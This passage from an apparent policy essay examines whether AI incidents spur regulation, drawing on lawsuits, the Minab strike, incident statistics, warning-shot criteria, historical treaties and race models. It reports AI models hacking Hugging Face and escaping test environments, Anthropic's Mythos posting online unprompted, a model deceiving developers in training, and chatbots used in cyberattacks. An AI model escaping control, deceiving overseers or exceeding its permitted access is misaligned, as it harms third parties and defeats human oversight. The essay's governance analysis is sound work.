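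States have since begun suing, as families did before them. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide. The suit also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI at that time and reported that courts have refused to let chatbot makers use Section 230 as a defense. Section 230 largely protects online companies from liability for what their users post, but a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product.

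Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The main charge is that OpenAI falsely advertised ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The attorneys general allege that ChatGPT has encouraged violence, suicide and delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They also allege that OpenAI designed it to make users dependent and collected children's data without proper consent. Much of this repeats the states' case against Meta, and the eight states share the same lawyers.

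These suits also cite the Hugging Face breach, so an incident that injured nobody has become evidence in cases about people who were injured. Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. State consumer laws may apply to the breach sooner than any new AI law does. But the suits will proceed in nine state courts, which can take a long time, as it did in the cigarette and opioid cases.

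### The school in Minab

The deadliest incident in which AI may have played a part has led to none of the responses in the table. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, a strike on a school in the city of Minab killed about 120 children. Maven, a targeting system run by the software company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

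Accounts of what went wrong differ. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the failure to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Amodei said a human makes the final decision in such strikes. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

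The strike on the school was one of the worst AI accidents on record if the system proposed the target and nobody had time to check it, but a familiar kind of military failure if a person chose the target from an old map. Only the Pentagon and its contractors have the information to determine which happened, and until that is known, reformers have little basis for a proposal.

### Which incidents draw a response

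Most AI incidents lead to no publicly visible response. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, as of March 2025. The database's editors had tagged only 48 of them with a response. They began tagging responses in 2023, and about 6 percent of new incidents since then have had one.

Even that figure is too high. The tag was meant for official statements by the company responsible, but nearly all of the 163 tagged reports were something else, such as a victim's reaction or a remark a journalist had obtained from a spokesperson. Only five were official statements a company had made on its own initiative. In those, the companies promised to learn from what had happened but did not say what they had learned or would do differently.

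Incidents with a clear culprit were less likely to draw a response. The same organization had built and operated the system in about 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with responses. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system were 9 percent of the total and 29 percent of those with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes, such as the fake nude images of girls that circulated at a New Jersey high school in 2023, which drew reactions from parents, police and legislators. Richards and colleagues suggest that people organize because they have no company to complain to. These responses reflect public reaction more than accountability, since nobody responsible had come forward.

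The victim's identity may also affect how a company responds. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages, but it opened an official investigation within a month when one of its AI systems harmed another organization. This evidence comes from a handful of cases, and Richards and colleagues call it tentative.

The Hugging Face breach fits the pattern. The victim was a company with its own security staff, and OpenAI published a detailed report 36 days after disclosing the breach, whereas Garcia had to sue. But the breach was also the first of its kind, so it would have drawn attention whoever the victim was.

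The database has serious gaps. It depends on English-language news, and a few editors submitted many of the reports. It also cannot include incidents that companies do not disclose, and an OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of test environments before.

### The money at stake

Anthropic went public on November 19, six weeks after its report on unintended actions. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The share price rose 17 percent on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The price fell below $83 within a week, but by December 4 it was about 45 percent above the offering price. Anthropic had warned buyers in its prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

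Anthropic's shares had no market price before July, so an event study cannot show what the incidents cost the company. In the sale, investors who knew about the incidents were still willing to pay a great deal. Perhaps they expected no rule strict enough to hurt profits. They may also have thought that strict rules would hurt smaller competitors more, as Philip Morris's rivals complained the 2009 tobacco law would.

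OpenAI gave up more, at least for now. Altman said it would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, while Anthropic had revenue of more than $11.5 billion.

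The largest possible European fine is small next to these figures. At its second-quarter pace OpenAI would take in about $27 billion a year, so its maximum fine, 3 percent of that, would be $0.8 billion, less than it lost in an average week of that quarter. Anthropic told investors that by the end of July its sales were running at more than $65 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or 2.4 percent of what it raised in November. The Commission also has a stronger power. It can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which would threaten the company's revenue. It has not yet used that power against either company.

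## Strategies for governing frontier AI that depend on incidents

The day after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked Hugging Face, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) asked whether the incident would finally lead to safety regulation. Many people who want binding rules for frontier AI hope that an incident will create the political will to pass them. They could wait for an incident, prepare so that lawmakers can act on one when it comes, or seek rules that can pass without one.

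### Waiting for a disaster

The best argument for waiting for an incident before regulating frontier AI is that governments usually regulate after something has gone wrong. The worst potential harms have not happened yet, so a lawmaker who acts now has to justify imposing costs on a profitable industry to prevent harm that nobody has seen. After a serious accident, the same lawmaker would be responding to harm that voters already knew about.

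*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* predicts that after an AI disaster, the public and politicians would turn on the company behind it, as they turned on nuclear power after Three Mile Island. Skeptics often point to COVID-19, which killed millions of people without persuading governments to prepare properly for the next pandemic. The essay argues that this comparison is misleading because most people regard a pandemic as a natural event, so there was no industry to punish.

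Three Mile Island is a poor example of public backlash constraining a profitable technology, because American utilities had already abandoned many planned reactors. Germany's exit from nuclear power after Fukushima is a better one, since it closed working plants at great cost to their owners. But Germany already had a phase-out plan, and voters knew which industry to blame.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development doubt that voters would know AI had caused a disaster. In their hypothetical scenario, an AI system that runs intensive care equipment lets several thousand patients die because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. Hospitals report the deaths one at a time and blame a power failure or a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. The real strike on the school in Minab has followed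 a similar course. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings, so the public did not know whether AI had played a part.

These campaigners also think it is wrong to hope for a disaster that would make their work easier. Their main practical point is that people recognize a warning only if they already know what it would mean. AI safety researchers had long said that a model deceiving its developers during training would be a clear sign of danger. When a 2024 experiment showed a model doing something close to this, experts disagreed about whether it counted, and the public hardly noticed.

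*What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists other incidents that drew little response. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, with AI doing about three-quarters of the work. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to.

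The essay suggests that the Hugging Face breach got more attention partly because OpenAI stressed how serious it was, whereas lesser-known security firms published the details of the Mexican attack and Anthropic described the Mythos escape deep inside a 244-page document. This is a guess from a few cases, and the Hugging Face breach also stood out because OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw. If the guess is right, AI companies have considerable control over which incidents become warning shots.

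### Eight criteria and a cyberattack

Advocates of halting the most advanced AI research have proposed eight criteria for judging whether an incident could lead to effective action. The table applies them to an attack in which hackers use AI to cut off fuel, power or water.

| Criterion | What it requires | How the cyberattack does |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | It could plausibly happen | Well, since hackers have cut off power and fuel even without AI |
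| Timely | It comes while rules could still prevent something worse | Probably well |
| Visceral | People feel its effects | Well, since a 2021 attack on an American fuel pipeline caused panic buying |
| Sudden | It happens quickly enough to be a shared moment | Uncertain, since many smaller attacks could make people used to them |
| Unexpected | It changes what people believe | Uncertain, since experts have predicted such attacks for years |
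| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Fairly well, since the speed of an attack can reveal AI |
| Provokes hostility | People turn against AI development | Poorly, since companies can offer AI as the defense |
| Response available | A workable proposal already has backers | Depends on preparation |

These strategies are weakest in assuming that an incident will make the public hostile to AI companies. After an attack, people want protection, and AI companies can sell it to them. When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state hackers had used Claude, it argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for cyber defense. If a foreign government used AI to cut off the power during a crisis, most of the anger would probably go to that government.

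Some of the criteria conflict, since an event will not surprise people who have listened to experts call it likely. Governments have also regulated technologies without an event that met all the criteria. The EPA issued its 1973 rule on leaded gasoline without a sudden disaster, and governments banned CFC sprays before anyone had observed the damage.

### Disasters that led to treaties

National rules may not be enough for AI, because companies can train models in many countries. Disasters have led to international agreements mainly where five conditions held:

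1. An existing institution could bring governments together.
2. The cause was clear.
3. The harm crossed borders.
4. The main governments' interests were compatible.
5. A solution was ready.

Chernobyl met these conditions unusually well. Its fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany, and its source was soon beyond dispute. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had both the Soviet Union and the Western countries as members, and its staff could draft treaties. Governments agreed within five months on two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on providing help afterwards, but neither required safer reactors.

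Fukushima had the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a nonbinding plan. After COVID-19, governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which they adopted in 2025 without the United States and without any power to enforce it. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the cause of an AI failure is usually harder to trace than the source of nuclear fallout. But these are a few famous cases, and a different selection might suggest different conditions under which incidents lead to governance.

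Three Mile Island suggests that incidents can also produce governance more slowly. The accident led to no treaty, but American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and after Chernobyl the industry copied that model worldwide. A small AI incident could be similarly useful if it created an institution that could be expanded after a later incident.

### Preparing for an incident

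The case histories support preparing for an incident more strongly than waiting for one, because an existing draft solution was one of the four conditions that recurred in cases where a technology was really constrained. Most of the preparations would be useful even if no dramatic incident came.

AI campaigners already have proposals to promote. According to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026), Representative Greg Casar of Texas was calling for mandatory testing, disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation by the day after OpenAI's announcement. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* proposes asking officials to agree in advance that a particular event would be a reason to act. Nobody could enforce such a promise, but an official who made it publicly would have to explain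 breaking it.

Lawmakers also need to hear about incidents. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident using the same four categories. Three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the behavior shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face breach arguably fit none of these categories. They add that officials often cannot tell whether an incident qualifies until they have the information a report would give them.

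The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, a violation of fundamental rights or serious damage to infrastructure or property. Of these, only property damage could plausibly describe the breach.

Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report unexpected behavior, dangerous new abilities and security failures, including those in unreleased models. To make this easier, companies could file some reports periodically and anonymously. Such concessions can work, since companies reported far more chemical risks to the EPA once it offered lower penalties.

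A report still contains only what the company chooses to put in it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent auditors with access to internal records, staff and unreleased models. They describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any important deception by the company. The methods for the third and fourth levels do not exist yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading companies reach the second level soon, and that a new body supervise the auditors, modeled on the one Congress created for accounting firms in 2002 after the Enron fraud.

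For the companies that signed the White House accord, how much their auditors can see will probably matter more than whether the companies hire auditors by the deadline.

Liability rules are also a form of preparation, because courts can apply them to the next incident without waiting for a new law. Using an economic model, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios, depending on how large the possible harm is compared with the benefits. Steven Shavell's objection still applies to the largest harms, because a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets.

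### Rules that overshoot or miss

An incident can also lead to bad rules. In 1865, after fatal accidents involving steam-powered road vehicles, Britain limited the vehicles to four miles per hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead of each one with a red flag. Parliament wrote these rules for steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons, but the four-mile-per-hour limit still applied to light motor cars in the 1890s.

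Early American steamboat safety laws did too little. Congress passed the first in 1838, after a boiler explosion killed about 150 people. It required inspectors to check that boilers were safe but didn't define "safe". Congress passed a stricter law in 1852, 33 days after another disaster. Local officials still carried out the inspections, and in 1865 the *Sultana*, which was overloaded and had a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed more than 1,000 people. Congress created a central inspection service in 1871.

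Readers who replied to *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* say AI rules could miss their targets in similar ways. Congress might stop the public from buying powerful chips while the leading laboratories carried on, or accidentally outlaw useful safety research.

A disaster could even speed up AI development. *Will there be warning shots?*, an article on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could then argue that they must quickly build a better AI to defend against pandemics. Some American states similarly loosened their gun laws after mass shootings.

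A law drafted in advance helps only if it fits the incident that happens. A law against models escaping from tests would do little about biological weapons. Broad regulatory powers adapt better to different incidents, as when the EPA used the Clean Air Act against lead and California used its permit system against Cruise.

### Rules that need no incident

Legislators often regulate AI without a disaster to prompt them. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. New York's governor has also imposed a one-year moratorium on data center permits, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

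Many of the state laws deal with matters such as deepfakes and biased decisions, and the record on frontier AI is weaker. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to assess the risks and be able to shut the models down. The state passed a milder law the next year, based mostly on disclosure. This is consistent with the history of the American drug law of 1938 and the car safety law of 1966, which would probably have passed without a scandal but seem to have been strengthened by one. Campaigners may be able to win a modest law without an incident but need one to strengthen it.

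The economic argument for acting before a disaster is that some damage is irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to one that improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some industries that have switched cannot go back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk a little. An industry should switch once the extra output it would gain now is larger than

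chance that the technology is dangerous × yearly rate at which the danger would appear × chance of being unable to go back × value of the future losses

In the main example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries using the technology when the disaster happens cannot stop using it, and the damage is one to five times an industry's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous would still be about 8 percent.

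Under the best policy, the technology would take about 40 years to reach every industry if its quality improved 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old technology's, and almost 60 years if it improved 1.8 points a year faster. More caution makes sense for the faster technology because its potential damage grows along with its abilities.

Companies would switch to the technology too early, since they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a different tax for each industry. If that is impractical, the government could keep the technology out of the most dangerous uses until more time has passed without a disaster.

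The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. The model starts with a new technology no better than the old one, so people lose little by waiting at first. It also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed however much they use the technology. If they learn mainly through use, holding back everywhere would delay the warning too, and a few limited trials would be better. Still, the model shows a basic problem with waiting for an incident, because the disaster that proves the danger may come after some industries can no longer go back to the old technology. ChatGPT spread quickly, reaching about 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022.

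### Leaders who are in danger themselves

Another argument for acting early is that AI threatens the people in charge. Politicians could usually wait for a disaster before acting on other products because their own lives were not obviously at risk. An AI system that escaped human control might kill everyone, including presidents and the heads of AI companies. On this view, leaders who understood the danger would treat it like the threat of war and would not need a smaller disaster to make them act. Supporters compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before the first test.

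Understanding a technology's power can also lead governments to hurry to build it, as happened with the nuclear bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, then made tens of thousands. They agreed on a hotline and a ban on nuclear tests above ground in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models why a shared danger may not stop a race. In the model, two rivals can each deploy a very powerful AI, and the first to do so takes the whole prize. If the AI proves unsafe, both suffer the same loss.

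Suppose the prize is worth $30 billion, deployment costs $10 billion, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each side $100 billion. The side that deploys first can expect

0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −6

or a loss of $6 billion. The side that lets its rival go first can expect to lose 0.2 × 100, or $20 billion. Each would therefore rather deploy first, even though it expects to lose money.

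If a warning shot convinces both sides that a disaster would cost $200 billion, the expected losses become $26 billion for the first side to deploy and $40 billion for the other. The difference is still $14 billion, so going first remains the better choice. Tan concludes that a warning shot alone would not slow the race and could speed it up if each side thought its own AI was safer than its rival's.

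A warning shot could help by leading to rules that change the payoffs. In this example, waiting would become the better choice if the side that deployed first had to post a bond of more than $70 billion, which it would lose if its AI proved unsafe. Giving the loser 30 percent of the prize would have the same effect. Tan stresses that the company must hand over the money before deployment, since nobody could collect it after a catastrophe. Companies could not afford a bond large enough for the worst disasters, but a smaller one would still discourage some reckless launches.

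The model probably understates the effect of a warning shot, which could make both sides doubt that their AI would work safely at all. If they lowered their estimate of that chance from 80 to 30 percent, the prize would no longer be worth the $10 billion cost. Tan also assumes that the race is already under way. An earlier RAND study of rivals deciding whether to start a race found that they could hold back together if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the advantage of winning. This is a reason to seek an agreement before a race becomes close.

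### How AI differs from the older cases

AI changes faster than the older products did. Most of the constraints in the case histories took years to put in place, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. A rule written for one model would soon be useless, just as the new OxyContin pill did nothing to prevent misuse of Opana.

AI may also do harm that nobody can undo. Developers cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, as carmakers can recall a defective car. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not first make a mistake that gave it away, so any warning would have to come from a weaker system. That may be too pessimistic, because current models are excellent at some tasks and poor at others, which makes visible failures more likely before a fatal one. The agents that attacked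 Hugging Face were skilled enough to escape from a test environment, yet the company still detected the break-in.

Rivalry with China gives American companies an argument against regulation that cigarette makers never had, but China's government has its own reasons to worry about AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that President Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. A Chinese standards committee has since added preventing loss of control to its principles. These plans do not show that China would slow down, but they suggest a subject on which both governments might agree. Competition can also give companies a reason to want a treaty, as when DuPont preferred worldwide limits on CFCs to limits in the United States alone.

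In other respects, AI should be easier to regulate than the older products. Its makers warn of its dangers, whereas cigarette companies spent decades denying that smoking was dangerous. Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings are a tactic to draw attention away from present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to suggest that only the companies can control what they build. Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them observed it.

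AI companies' warnings could be both sincere and convenient, and they have legal consequences either way. People who sued over cigarettes and C8 needed internal documents to show what the companies knew. AI companies have published much of that kind of evidence themselves, although a warning in a share prospectus also protects a company against investors who later claim it hid the risk.

Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a regulator could inspect them all. The US government has already used the power this gives it. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models and then lifted them by letter, less than a month before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls but set no criteria for doing so and no standard for other companies.

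This advantage will last only while training a leading model takes enormous amounts of specialized hardware. If training became cheap, the rules could be as hard to enforce as some countries' bans on strong encryption, which people now use in ordinary messaging apps.
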